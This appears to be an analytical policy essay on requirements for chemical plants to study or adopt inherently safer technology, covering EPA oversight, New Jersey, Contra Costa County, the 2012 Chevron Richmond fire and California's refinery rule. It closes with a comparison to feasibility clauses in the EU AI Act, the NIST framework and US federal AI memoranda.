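The number of inspectors later fell. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the program in its 2022 report *Chemical Facilities and Climate Change*. According to HSToday, GAO found that EPA had 35 credentialed inspectors in 2020, including contractors, the fewest in a decade. If EPA still oversaw about 87 percent of the plants, there were about 285 plants per inspector.

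| Measure | Plants inspected per year | Average time between visits at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's target, 2010–2012 | 5% | 20 years |
| Actual inspections, 2012 | 625 | 18 years |
| EPA's minimum target, 2013 | 4% | 25 years |
| Actual inspections, latest year in GAO's review | 284 | about 35 years |

(The 2013 target comes from an evaluation of the program by EPA (2015).)

At the slowest inspection pace, a plant that repeats its study every five years would complete seven studies between visits. The pandemic may have lowered the latest count. More recent figures are hard to compare. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, a web page about its campaign to reduce chemical accidents, lists 133 program inspections in the first three quarters of fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025, EPA reports 472 "compliance monitoring activities," which also include work under other laws.

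The averages also hide differences between plants, because EPA tells its regional offices to favor dangerous ones. In 2011 and 2012, a quarter of inspections were supposed to be at high-risk plants, partly in response to an earlier audit. EHS Today's *EPA Inspector General* reported in 2009 that more than half of the high-risk plants had never been inspected by EPA, including 162 where a worst-case accident could affect more than 100,000 people. EPA also lacked a full list of the plants it was supposed to oversee. In three states, EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program* (2009) identified 48 plants that held large amounts of covered chemicals but had not filed a risk management plan.

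Inspections were also often shallow. In the 2013 audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General found no record that 15 of the 45 inspectors had met the minimum training requirements. EPA had set no minimum scope for any inspection, and inspectors' reports generally did not explain how closely they had examined each part of a plant's program. The auditors watched only two inspections, but found that the inspectors did little to verify what the plants had done.

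EPA has since fixed some of this. By 2016 it had completed its corrective actions on training, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Has Developed Measures to Improve Training for Risk Management Program Inspectors* (2016). Its recent courses cover process hazard analysis. They can teach an inspector to recognize a careless hazard review, but probably not to dispute the price of a new alkylation unit.

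EPA has done less to share knowledge between plants. GAO recommended an information system to track the deficiencies that inspectors commonly find. According to EHS Daily Advisor, EPA agreed with the goal but said it did not need a database because it could consult its regional inspectors periodically. That may be enough for spotting common violations, but it is less suitable for checking feasibility claims. If a Texas company called a catalyst unworkable, the inspector there would have to learn from a colleague that a refinery in Utah already uses it.

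### Could EPA check the studies if it wanted to?

The shortage of inspectors partly reflects priorities. The 2024 rule would require only 662 plants to assess whether inherently safer options are practicable, or about 132 assessments a year over a five-year cycle. If two engineers spent two weeks reviewing each one, the work would take about 530 engineer-weeks a year, or a dozen full-time engineers. At $250,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, about a ninth of the $27 million that EPA expects companies to spend on the assessments.

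The two weeks and the salary are both guesses, and the government may struggle to recruit a dozen experienced refinery and chemical engineers. But even if the true cost were three times as high, checking the assessments would cost much less than writing them.

Private auditors could do some of the checking, but the audits that the 2024 rule requires are compliance audits. An auditor could correctly report that the refinery has assessed its options as the rule requires, and never consider whether $200 million is a realistic price. The rule requires an independent audit after a reportable accident, or when a regulator orders one because of dangerous conditions at a plant. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) reports that EPA now proposes either to drop this requirement or to limit it to plants with two reportable accidents in five years.

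### Fewer plants to watch

New Jersey has a much easier task, because its about 88 plants had only 128 covered processes in October 2023, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection. One full-time inspector would give the state about three times the coverage EPA had in 2020. But the state's reviewers lack the power to reject a finding, however unconvincing.

Contra Costa County has that power. It oversees fewer than ten sites under its ordinance and audits each at least every three years, so its engineers can get to know a refinery better than an EPA inspector with 285 plants can. Of the three regulators, only the county can both examine a company's reasons closely and reject them.

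EPA plans to seek safer technology through enforcement, but it would still need these resources. It would have to show that a particular option suits a particular plant, and the company's engineers could contest every figure. EPA finalized 237 enforcement cases to reduce chemical accidents in fiscal 2025, but that total does not show how many led a plant to adopt a safer process. The plan also gives priority to plants that have already had an accident, which is too late to prevent the rare disasters that worry people most.

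### How a study turns into paperwork

An unchecked study can become a formality even if nobody acts dishonestly. Suppose a careful study costs a company $100,000 and a superficial one costs $20,000. If the company is inspected every 35 years on average, it has about a 14 percent chance of an inspection in a five-year cycle. If the inspector has a 10 percent chance of recognizing a superficial study, the company's chance of being caught is about 1.4 percent. The careful study would then be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $5.6 million. If the inspector had an 80 percent chance of recognizing a superficial study, the fine would only have to exceed $700,000.

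These prices are invented, but the calculation shows why skilled inspectors can matter as much as frequent inspections. It omits the company's own reasons to do a careful study, such as protecting its workers and equipment. Where those reasons are weak, the team will tend to produce whatever the inspector can see. It may copy the last report, update the date and put some text under every heading on the checklist.

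Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) set out a theory of when governments should require companies to plan, instead of regulating their actions or results. Coglianese and Lazer argued that requiring planning works best when companies differ too much for one prescribed technology and their results are hard to measure. Both conditions apply to chemical accidents. But Coglianese and Lazer also warned that a company has little reason to plan seriously, or to carry out its plan, where its interests diverge from the public's. The government then has to check the plans or require action.

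Their examples came from food safety, industrial safety and pollution, and they did not estimate how much such rules achieve. Lori Bennear tried to measure this in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) by comparing manufacturing plants in states that required pollution-prevention planning with plants elsewhere. Plants under the planning rules cut their toxic releases more, and the difference lasted for up to six years after a state adopted its rule. The comparison group makes this better evidence than New Jersey's count of safety measures. The result also suggests that planning rules can work for a while, perhaps until companies have made the cheap improvements. But routine pollution differs from rare accidents, because a company can see its releases fall from one year to the next, and wasted chemicals cost it money.

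The *Nimrod Review* (2009), by the British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, describes a safety study that failed badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to identify serious hazards and show that they are under control. Haddon-Cave found that it missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that a careful safety case would have caught them. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems prepared the safety case but left many hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, approved the work without reading the reports.

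One disaster cannot show how common such failures are, and an inquiry into a fatal crash will naturally find fault with the paperwork. But the Nimrod had both a formal study and an independent reviewer, and neither helped, because the reviewer did not examine the study's contents. People also assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it was old, and a chemical plant team that has run the same process for thirty years without a major release can make a similar assumption.

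Drew Rae and David Provan offered a broader explanation in *Safety Work Versus the Safety of Work* (2019). Safety work is everything an organization does in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings and reports. The safety of work is whether people get hurt. Rae and Provan argued that safety work has other uses, such as reassuring managers and satisfying regulators, so an organization may keep doing it without evidence that it prevents accidents. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much safety work is useless, but it explains why a study of safer options could continue for decades after it stopped changing anything.

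### EPA's argument that assessment without adoption is paperwork

EPA similarly argues in its 2026 proposal that assessing whether safer technology is practicable, without adopting any measure, would not help companies protect workers or neighbors. It therefore wants to remove what it calls "an overly burdensome paperwork requirement."

Even if an assessment is useless without adoption, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a government could either drop the assessment or require adoption. The choice depends on whether adoption would be worth its cost. EPA's break-even calculation addresses that question but does not settle it.

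EPA's proposal would also create the situation the agency describes. Under the 2024 rule, the same 662 plants must both assess inherently safer options and adopt a safeguard, so they would be left with an assessment alone only if EPA removed the adoption duty, as it proposes. The agency could reply that the two duties were never closely connected, because a refinery can find a new catalyst practicable and then build a blast wall instead. That is a fair criticism of the 2024 rule, but it could equally justify requiring companies to adopt the options they find practicable.

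A required study can be useful even when plants have no duty to act on it. New Jersey's analysis-only mandate probably prompted at least some of the measures that its plants reported. EPA partly accepts this point, since it would keep an evaluation for new processes with no duty to adopt anything. Its reason is that a design is easier to change than a built plant, which implies that a study alone can be useful when change is cheap. The dispute is then about how many existing plants still have cheap options.

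### What companies' reasons could reveal

EPA also proposes that companies report which kinds of safer design they considered when evaluating new processes, and which they used. They would give their reasons for rejecting a design, such as cost or technical infeasibility, and for adopting one, such as cost savings, accident prevention or a regulatory requirement.

This could give EPA some of the knowledge it lacks about other plants. Suppose twenty companies build similar units over several years. Twelve use a less dangerous catalyst, and eight reject it as technically infeasible. Some of the eight may have good reasons, but EPA would know which companies to ask. If most of the eight cited cost instead, a subsidy or a requirement to use the catalyst might change their decisions, but better technical guidance would not. If companies that adopted safer designs often cited regulatory requirements,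 that would be evidence against EPA's view that companies choose such designs without being told to.

The data would have serious limits. A company that ticks "cost" as its reason would not reveal whether the safer design was 2 percent or 200 percent more expensive. Companies might also pick the reason that sounds best, and EPA would need to examine some of the underlying studies to find out whether they had. Existing plants, which are the main subject of the dispute, would not report at all. New processes would not have to comply until three years after the rule takes effect, so useful comparisons could take a decade.

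EPA justifies the collection partly by saying that state and local data are too limited to show whether these studies work. If so, EPA could find out with little effort by asking existing plants for the same information before exempting them.

### What a written record can do

A report can matter even when no regulator tests it, as Lisa Jackson expected in New Jersey. Suppose a refinery reports that it could feasibly keep less acid on site, decides not to, and then has a release. Injured neighbors could use the report to show that the refinery knew of a safer option. Without it, they would have to prove what the refinery's managers had considered years earlier.

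Fear of lawsuits can also make the report worse, because a company's lawyers may prefer a short list of options and a vague reason for rejecting each one. The report is therefore most useful when the regulator specifies what it should contain, as Contra Costa's guidance does.

Writing a study can also lead to discoveries. An engineer who has to explain why the plant needs 20 tons of a chemical may find that nobody remembers the reason. Such discoveries are more likely in the first study than in the fourth, which fits New Jersey's better results in its first round and the fading effect that Bennear found.

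Workers are well placed to test such explanations because they know how the plant runs in practice. EPA's *Guidance for on-site compliance evaluations under CAA §112(r)* explains that employees and their representatives have a legal right to take part in federal inspections, though this helps only if an inspector comes. An operator could then tell the inspector that the detectors described in the report as an adequate substitute for a smaller inventory have been out of order since spring.

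### Who can read the reasons

Neighbors have less access. In The New Lede's *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*, Phillip Stagg, a process-safety specialist and officer of a United Steelworkers local, argued that people have a right to know when a company declines a safer alternative. The 2024 rule only partly grants that right. Anyone who lives, works or spends significant time within six miles of a plant could request information about its chemicals, its accidents and certain safety recommendations the company had declined. EPA describes these as recommendations about gaps between a plant's original design standards and current ones. A decision to keep using HF would not obviously count.

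EPA proposes to end these requests and publish a fixed set of information about each plant online, including the names of its chemicals, their safety data sheets, its accident history and its emergency arrangements. This would save companies about $12.8 million a year, and residents would no longer have to ask. But residents could not learn from this information whether the company had considered a safer process or why it had rejected one.

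EPA would send people who wanted anything more to their local emergency planning committee. A 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so roughly a third of committees may be unable to help.

The main argument against wider access is security. In 2000 the Justice Department warned that collecting scattered public information about plants in one place could help terrorists choose targets. EPA relied on this warning when it repealed earlier disclosure rules in 2019. A 1999 law also restricts access to companies' estimates of how far a worst-case release would spread, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). People can read these estimates in federal reading rooms, but the rooms are few and often far from the plants. Residents who want to judge a refusal therefore have trouble finding out how many people the existing process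 puts at risk.

The evidence that releasing this information is dangerous is weak. EPA cites a database of deliberate attacks on process industries that, excluding transport and pipelines, contains no terrorist event in North America since the 1970s. The agency says it knows of no new data linking the information's release to crime. Secrecy might be one reason for the lack of such events, so the record does not prove that publishing everything would be safe. But a company can disclose that it rejected a different catalyst because of its price without revealing where its tanks are or how its alarms work.

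Secrecy may also make the plants less safe. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Inspector General Rips Risk Management Plan Follow-Up* (2009) suggested that the government lost interest in the plants' dangers once the plans became secret. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but a shortage of inspectors would also explain the neglect. In its 2026 proposal, EPA still endorses its earlier finding that public disclosure of the plans would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents.

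Trade secrets are harder to deal with. New Jersey's rule has a subchapter on confidentiality, as Justia's *New Jersey Administrative Code* shows. A specialty chemical maker may be unable to explain why a substitute would ruin its product without revealing the recipe. A public summary could still name the rejected option, state the reason and give the cost as a range. A union specialist or a university engineer could compare the summary with what other plants have done, and in Contra Costa a resident could take any objection to the Board of Supervisors. Only a regulator with access to the confidential version could check the detailed prices and recipes behind the company's claim, and it would still need engineers with the time to read it.

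## Did a duty to adopt "to the greatest extent feasible" do better?

Unlike New Jersey, Contra Costa County requires companies to adopt feasible safer options and lets officials reject a company's excuse for not adopting one. If study requirements failed mainly because they left the choice to the company, plants in the county should have changed more than New Jersey's did. They probably did, though there is little evidence. But one refinery in the county kept a corroding pipe in service for ten years after its staff first advised replacing it.

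### How the ordinance grew

The county's supervisors acted after a run of serious accidents in the 1990s. According to *Applying Inherently Safer Systems*, a conference paper on the county's experience, three accidents killed six people, and more than 20,000 people sought medical attention after one release.

The duty that took effect in January 1999 was narrow. A company had to consider inherently safer systems when its hazard review called for a fix and when it designed a new process. It did not have to reconsider an existing unit if the hazard review had raised no concern. In 2000 the supervisors also required companies to document why a safer option was impractical and to give reasons for declining any action a hazard review had recommended.

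The early results resembled New Jersey's. *The Regulation of Inherent Safety* (Moore, 2003) described the first years as frustrating for both sides. Companies thought the requirement was unrealistic for existing plants, while officials thought companies were not taking it seriously. Most of the actions that followed hazard reviews added or improved safeguards, and only a few removed or shrank a hazard. The county's health department called the reduction in existing hazards "minor if any at all." Moore, a process-safety consultant, defended the companies, arguing that safeguards were often the sensible answer and that reducing risk mattered more than how a company did it.

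Supervisor Donna Gerber proposed letting the health department dictate the technology when a company refused a safer option, but Moore opposed the idea. The department instead proposed a separate study of every existing process. It introduced these studies through guidance in November 2002, and companies were already doing them every five years when the supervisors added them to the ordinance in 2014 (Contra Costa County, 2024).

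Chevron's refinery is subject to the City of Richmond's own ordinance. The city passed it in December 2001 with the same requirements as the county's, and county engineers administer it. The county amended its ordinance in 2006, but Richmond did not adopt the changes until February 2013, six months after the Chevron fire. At the time of the fire, the refinery was therefore still under the city's 2001 ordinance, which included the county's documentation duties from 2000. The delay probably didn't affect the choice of pipe, because the 2006 amendments mainly concerned staffing, maintenance procedures, security and safety culture.

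### The pipe at Chevron's refinery

The pipe carried light gas oil at 640°F from the column that separates the refinery's crude oil into its components. At such temperatures, sulfur compounds in the oil react with the iron in steel and thin the pipe from the inside. Chromium slows this reaction, but the pipe, which dated from 1976, was made of carbon steel, which contains little chromium. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Interim Investigation Report Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), the wall near the break was originally about a third of an inch thick and had lost 90 percent of that thickness.

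Chevron's own specialists understood the danger. They made at least six recommendations between 2002 and 2011 to inspect the line more closely or upgrade its metal, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Draft Interim Report on 2012 Chevron Fire* (2013):

- In 2002, the same kind of corrosion caused a major failure at Chevron's refinery in Salt Lake City. Chevron then inspected the Richmond line more closely and found rapid thinning in the section that later burst. Staff recommended replacing it, but management did not, and nobody inspected that section again.
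- In 2006, 2007 and 2009, staff made further recommendations, which management did not carry out.
- In 2011, during a maintenance shutdown, inspectors found significant thinning elsewhere on the line. Chevron replaced some sections but not the critical one. Managers decided that the measurements did not justify better metal, but these came from the pipe's elbows, which corrode more slowly than its straight sections.

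On August 6, 2012, workers noticed oil dripping from the line. Chevron's procedure was to shut the unit down and then look for the cause, but managers kept it running while firefighters pulled off insulation to find the leak. One of their tools probably punctured the pipe. After a brief fire and a jet of hot oil, managers decided to shut the unit down, but the pipe tore open before they could.

A cloud of vapor engulfed 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 escaped, including a firefighter whose engine was burning around him. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 residents sought treatment for breathing problems, headaches and other complaints, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

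### Why the ordinance did not reach the pipe

Chevron never had to claim that a better pipe was infeasible, because the ordinance's duties applied to new processes and to fixes recommended in hazard reviews, and the advice to upgrade this pipe came from corrosion specialists. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* on its advice to the state reports that the team that reviewed the crude unit's hazards had not identified this type of corrosion as a possible cause of a leak. Under the 2002 guidance, the unit should also have had at least one separate study of safer systems before the fire. But if the team for that study relied on the same hazard review, it had little reason to ask about the pipe's metal.

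The U.S. Chemical Safety Board went further and found that the city and county ordinances encouraged safer technology but did not require it. It also found that Chevron did not have to document its decision against upgrading the pipe. These findings seem too strong as a description of the whole ordinance, given the documentation duties of 2000. In a later proposal, Contra Costa Health Services, as the department was then called, treated implementation "to the greatest extent feasible" as an existing duty for new processes and hazard-review fixes. But the Board was right about the pipe, because Chevron's decision involved neither a new process nor a hazard-review fix.

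Chevron's own policy called for inherently safer technology in designs and upgrades, but the Board found no documented, thorough analysis behind its choice of metals. This was still true when Chevron rebuilt the unit after the fire and chose an alloy with 9 percent chromium. In 2001, it had installed stainless steel, which resists this corrosion nearly 15 times better, on the same line in a nearly identical unit at its El Segundo refinery. Chlorides can crack stainless steel, so Chevron may have had a good reason for choosing the alloy, but nobody outside the company could tell without a written comparison.

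The Board concluded that better metal could have prevented the fire. A new pipe of the same metal could have prevented it too. The old pipe lost about 0.29 inches in 36 years, an average of 0.008 inches a year. If Chevron had replaced it with identical carbon steel in 2002, the new pipe would have been about two and a half times as thick in 2012 as the one that burst, even if it had corroded at three times that average rate. Shutting the unit down when the leak appeared would also have spared the 19 employees. The fire is therefore strong evidence that a company can ignore its own experts, but weaker evidence that it needed a duty to adopt safer designs. Better metal does make the refinery less dependent on someone noticing the corrosion and acting in time.

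### The Board's recommendations and the 2014 amendments

In April 2013 the Board asked the city, the county and the state to require companies to study safer systems and use them to the greatest extent feasible. The goal was to meet the British ALARP standard. Every hazard review and every management review of a process change would automatically trigger a study. Companies would also have to do one before new construction, rebuilds and significant repairs, and when deciding what to fix after an accident.

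County staff circulated a draft that September. Communities for a Better Environment and its co-signers, including a labor health program at the University of California, Berkeley, raised several objections in their letter besides those about profits and enforcement. The draft did not clearly require companies to document every hazard and possible safeguard a team identified, so officials might not be able to check how the team had dealt with each one. It also never mentioned the hierarchy of controls, the ranking that puts removing a hazard ahead of guarding against it.

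Communities for a Better Environment and its co-signers also objected to exempting some flaring incidents, in which a refinery burns off gas. Bay Area refineries had reported at least 49 flaring incidents with emergency causes since March 2010, and the groups saw these as early signs of dangerous faults. They wanted the county to withhold permits for new units from companies that were violating the safer-systems rules in old ones, because fines were too small to deter a profitable refinery. They also suggested paying for independent experts to advise residents and workers, or letting citizens sue.

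Some of the eventual detail went into guidance, which Contra Costa Health describes as a compromise among the committee's members. On several issues, including how to put safer systems into practice, the members agreed on fuller guidance instead of further changes to the ordinance.

The 2014 amendments adopted the ALARP goal and added studies for major changes to a process. Companies also had to analyze whether their existing safeguards were effective, and to report safety indicators every year.

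After an accident, the rule requires a study only if a major change is recommended. If an investigation instead recommends replacing a worn part with an identical one, the company may not have to ask whether a different part would be safer. This gap would have mattered at Chevron, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* for Richmond acknowledges it. The county answered that new state rules required reviews of corrosion and other kinds of damage, which should cover such replacements. The Board accepted this and closed its recommendations to the city and the county on May 11, 2018, as "Acceptable Alternative Action." It based its decision on what the new rules required and cited no evidence about what plants had done under them.

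### What the plants reported

Each year the county publishes a list of the safer systems that plants say they have adopted. The tables in Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022) cover six sites, two of them in Richmond, from July 2020 to June 2021. They list 38 measures, counting an entry that gives no number as a single measure.

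| Category in the county's tables | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | 7 | Different chemicals in a process (2); equipment taken out of service (2); chemicals eliminated from a process (1) |
| Passive | 12 | Changes to the layout or design of equipment (5); equipment repaired, added or replaced (6) |
| Active | 8 | Alarms or equipment changes to prevent upsets (6) |
| Procedural | 11 | Changes to procedures to reduce errors (11) |

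Only seven of the 38 changes were inherent by Contra Costa County's own categories, though the county calls them all "inherently safer systems." That proportion is slightly higher than in New Jersey, where three of the state's 29 published examples clearly removed or shrank a hazard. The figures are hard to compare because New Jersey chose which examples to publish and counted each type of change once per sector, while Contra Costa's plants counted repeated changes separately.

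The difference in the number of measures is larger. The three refineries under the two ordinances reported 36 measures in one year, six of them inherent. New Jersey's two refinery reports from 2016 to mid-2021 listed five measures in total. New Jersey may have grouped similar changes that Contra Costa counted separately, and a large refinery has more to change than a small one. Even so, this is the best sign that the adoption duty made companies do more. It does not show that they removed more danger, because the tables omit how toxic the eliminated chemicals were and how much of them the plants had held.

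*Inherently Safer Design Protocol for Process Hazard Analysis* (Rayner Brown, 2020), a thesis at Dalhousie University in Canada, reviewed the annual reports from 2002 to 2019. Rayner Brown collected examples for other companies to copy and did not count how often plants made each type of change. Some of the changes she found reduced a hazard substantially. One plant installed a different reactor to cut its inventory of ammonia, and another replaced stored propane with piped natural gas. Others stopped using caustic chemicals to treat boiler water or dismantled equipment they no longer needed.

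But Rayner Brown's longest group of substitutions is better materials, such as stainless steel in place of carbon steel. She classes these as inherently safer, as the Chemical Safety Board does, while the county's 2022 tables list a change of metal as passive. She also counts design changes that make a hazard less likely or less severe. Applying her rules to the changes in metal, layout and design in the 2022 tables could raise the number of inherent measures from seven of 38 to 13, without making the plants any safer.

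### Fewer severe accidents, for several possible reasons

Contra Costa Health Services reports that major accidents have become less severe since 1999, with minor irregularities. In the year covered by the 2022 report, the four sites under the county's ordinance had no major accidents and the two in Richmond had one. Rayner Brown describes a similar decline from 1999 to 2018 in a measure that combines the number and severity of accidents, but she cautions that there are too few accidents a year to establish the cause.

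The decline in accidents has other likely explanations. The supervisors passed the ordinance after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some decline was likely even without it. The same plants also had to follow three other safety programs, and besides safer options, the ordinance itself required regular audits, investigations of the root causes of accidents, and programs to reduce human error. Any of these could have prevented accidents at a plant that never removed a hazard.

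The county took no legal enforcement action and imposed no penalties in the 2022 reporting period. This could mean that companies complied once an engineer pointed out a problem, or that officials rarely put much pressure on them. The annual report doesn't give the number of times the department has rejected a company's claim that a safer option was infeasible. That number, and what the companies then did, would help distinguish between these explanations.

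### California's rule for refineries

California responded to the Chevron fire with a statewide refinery rule that took effect on October 1, 2017. Each refinery must carry out a separate "hierarchy of hazard controls analysis" of every existing process. It had to analyze half of these processes within three years and all of them within five, and it must update each analysis at least every five years. It must also analyze new processes, major changes, and recommendations that follow from a major accident or from a hazard review that finds a major accident possible.

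The rule limits the company's discretion in several ways, according to the text that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reproduces:

- The team must include at least one employee who currently works on the process, and it must consult specialists in corrosion and other damage where necessary.
- It must look for publicly available information on measures that refineries and related industries already use, or that public agencies have required or recommended.
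- It must recommend eliminating each hazard to the greatest extent feasible, then reducing what remains, and only then adding passive, active and procedural safeguards, in that order.
- The company must implement the recommendations under the rule's general procedure for handling them, and it must keep the report for as long as the process exists.

The required search for known measures is the most useful addition because it makes it harder for a team to leave a well-known alternative off its list. Neither New Jersey nor the original Contra Costa ordinance did much to prevent such omissions. In Chevron's case, a corrosion specialist who consulted the industry's published guidance would probably have asked about using a better metal. But the search covers only public information, so it might have missed the company's own choice of stainless steel in El Segundo.

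Refineries still have a good deal of control, because the company's own team decides how far it is feasible to eliminate a hazard, and the rule's section on these analyses does not require a regulator to approve the result. In January 2014, investigators at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had proposed a stricter system in *CSB Investigation of Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014). A refinery would submit a safety case showing that it had reduced its risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the regulator could reject it and demand more. The investigators warned that the safety case must not become a "check-the-box exercise," as it had for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

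There is little evidence on whether the California rule works. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed its recommendation to the state on May 30, 2018, less than eight months after the rule took effect and more than two years before refineries had to finish half of their first analyses. The Board's web page, *California Refinery Safety*, calls the state's actions a model for the country, but it praises the new rules themselves and offers no measured results. Refineries must now file public safety indicators every year (Messer 2026, *Board Action Report*), which may eventually show whether leaks and equipment failures have declined. The indicators would be more useful for judging this rule if the state also published how many hazards each refinery had eliminated and how many recommendations to eliminate hazards it had declined.

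### EPA's duty to adopt one safeguard

EPA's 2024 rule limits discretion differently. A plant in the smaller group can no longer finish its study and do nothing. It must adopt at least one passive measure or its equivalent, but it doesn't have to make an expensive substitution, even if one is practicable.

Under EPA's rule, a refinery in Chevron's position could have complied by replacing the pipe with better metal, or by building a dike elsewhere in the process and leaving the pipe alone. Contra Costa's duty to adopt whatever is feasible is stricter, but it takes more effort to enforce because an official has to judge every refusal to adopt a measure. An inspector enforcing EPA's rule mainly has to confirm that the dike exists, unless the company relies on a combination of active and procedural measures, which would require comparing risks.

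The federal duty has not yet applied to any plant, so it has no results.

### What an adoption duty leaves unsolved

Of the five explanations for weak study requirements, an adoption duty best addresses the company's control over the decision. Contra Costa County can reject a company's refusal to adopt a measure, and it limits the company's claims about cost. Both powers improve on New Jersey's rule, and the larger number of measures in the county is consistent with their having an effect.

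A duty to adopt "safer systems" still has the benchmark problem, because a company can meet much of the duty with alarms and new procedures if officials accept those as safer systems. Compliance is also still hard to check. The county can do it because it has six sites and engineers who visit regularly, but California's workplace safety agency spent only 150 inspector-hours on planned inspections of the Richmond refinery between 2006 and the fire. A duty to adopt may also make companies less candid in their studies, as EPA warned in its 2026 proposal.

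The Chevron fire points to a problem earlier in the process. The people who knew that the pipe was corroding did not write the hazard review, so the safer option never reached the study that the law governed. A stricter test of feasibility would not have helped, but it might have helped to require that every internal recommendation to replace dangerous equipment go into the formal study and receive a written answer from management.

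## Would feasibility and cost clauses fail the same way in AI rules?

The AI rules closest to a duty to study or adopt safer options are one article of the EU's AI Act, one line of a voluntary American framework and two memoranda on how US federal agencies may use AI. Each lets someone decide that a safer option is impractical. Leading AI developers also have their own safety policies, with exceptions that lawmakers could copy.

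### The closest AI texts

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a place at a school or a public service. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then eliminate or reduce them "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development" (European Commission, *Article 9*, as amended in July 2026). The provider adds controls for risks that design cannot eliminate, and gives information and sometimes training to the organizations that use the system. EPA's order of preference for chemical plants is similar.

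This is an adoption duty, but a narrow one. The provider has to improve the system it is building but does not have to compare it with a different kind of system. A company could spend months making a hiring model fairer without considering whether a short written test would be enough.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers that comparison in its *AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing AI risks. Under item Manage 2.1, organizations should take account of "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods." This is the nearest thing in AI to asking a refinery whether it could make gasoline without HF. But the framework is voluntary, and users can choose which of its items to apply.

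The White House budget office went further for federal agencies in memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024. Before using AI that could affect people's safety or rights, an agency had to assess its effects and follow a list of minimum practices, or stop using it. If the agency could not measure the benefits, it had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and kept the same two grounds for waivers.

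| Text | Study, disclosure or adoption | Who judges feasibility | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Adoption of feasible design measures, with documentation | Usually the provider | Law, but the duty has not started |
| NIST framework, Manage 2.1 | Study of non-AI alternatives | The organization using the framework | Voluntary |
| M-24-10 and M-25-21 | Study, and adoption of set practices; agencies report waivers to the budget office | The agency's chief AI officer | M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply |

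Amendments postponed the start of the EU's duty to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty therefore has no results to judge yet, and neither does the federal study of safer chemical options.

Neither waiver ground in the memoranda mentions money, but an agency that can't afford to test a system could still argue that waiting for the tests would delay critical work. The official who decides belongs to the agency that wants to use the system. The budget office at least learns of each waiver, whereas under New Jersey's chemical rule the company can decline an option without anyone's permission.

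### What "technically feasible" concedes

The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had stricter wording, requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, argued that this requirement was unworkable because a provider can always take one more precaution and needs to know when it may stop.

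The two researchers drew on the history of medical devices, where the Commission insisted on the same phrase and left no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer had done enough. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. The ban on considering cost may therefore have hidden the analysis from regulators without stopping companies from doing it. This evidence comes from an industry group and some published advice, so it does not show how many manufacturers hid their analysis.

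In practice, certifiers came to accept "state-of-the-art" measures as proof that a company had reduced risk as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought "state of the art" meant little more than current good practice in the industry. In AI, large technology companies would largely set that practice. The researchers noted that Google had announced it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted to avoid falling behind OpenAI. If industry practice defines what is possible, competition can lower the standard even when the law does not let companies weigh cost.

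The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, along with wording that would let providers weigh costs and benefits more openly. The final law includes the phrase but only some of Parliament's accompanying proposals. Article 9 omits the requirements that remaining risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable and that providers involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant.

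Read alone, "technically feasible" is a stricter standard than the one in the chemical rules, which define feasibility to include economic factors. Under the AI wording, a provider is excused only from what it doesn't know how to do. If a known technique would make a hiring model fairer but double its price, the technique is still technically feasible.

Other parts of Article 9 still let providers consider cost. The measures it requires need only be "appropriate and targeted," and the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. That second limit is circular, much like Contra Costa's definition of a safer system. A provider that thinks a risk is too expensive to reduce can argue that the article doesn't cover it, in which case the provider wouldn't have to justify refusing to reduce it.

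Unlike New Jersey's rule, Article 9 also requires the risk that remains after all feasible measures to be acceptable. A New Jersey plant that finds no feasible substitute for a toxic chemical may keep using it, however dangerous it is, but an AI provider that cannot make its system safe enough should not sell it, even if it has done everything technically possible.

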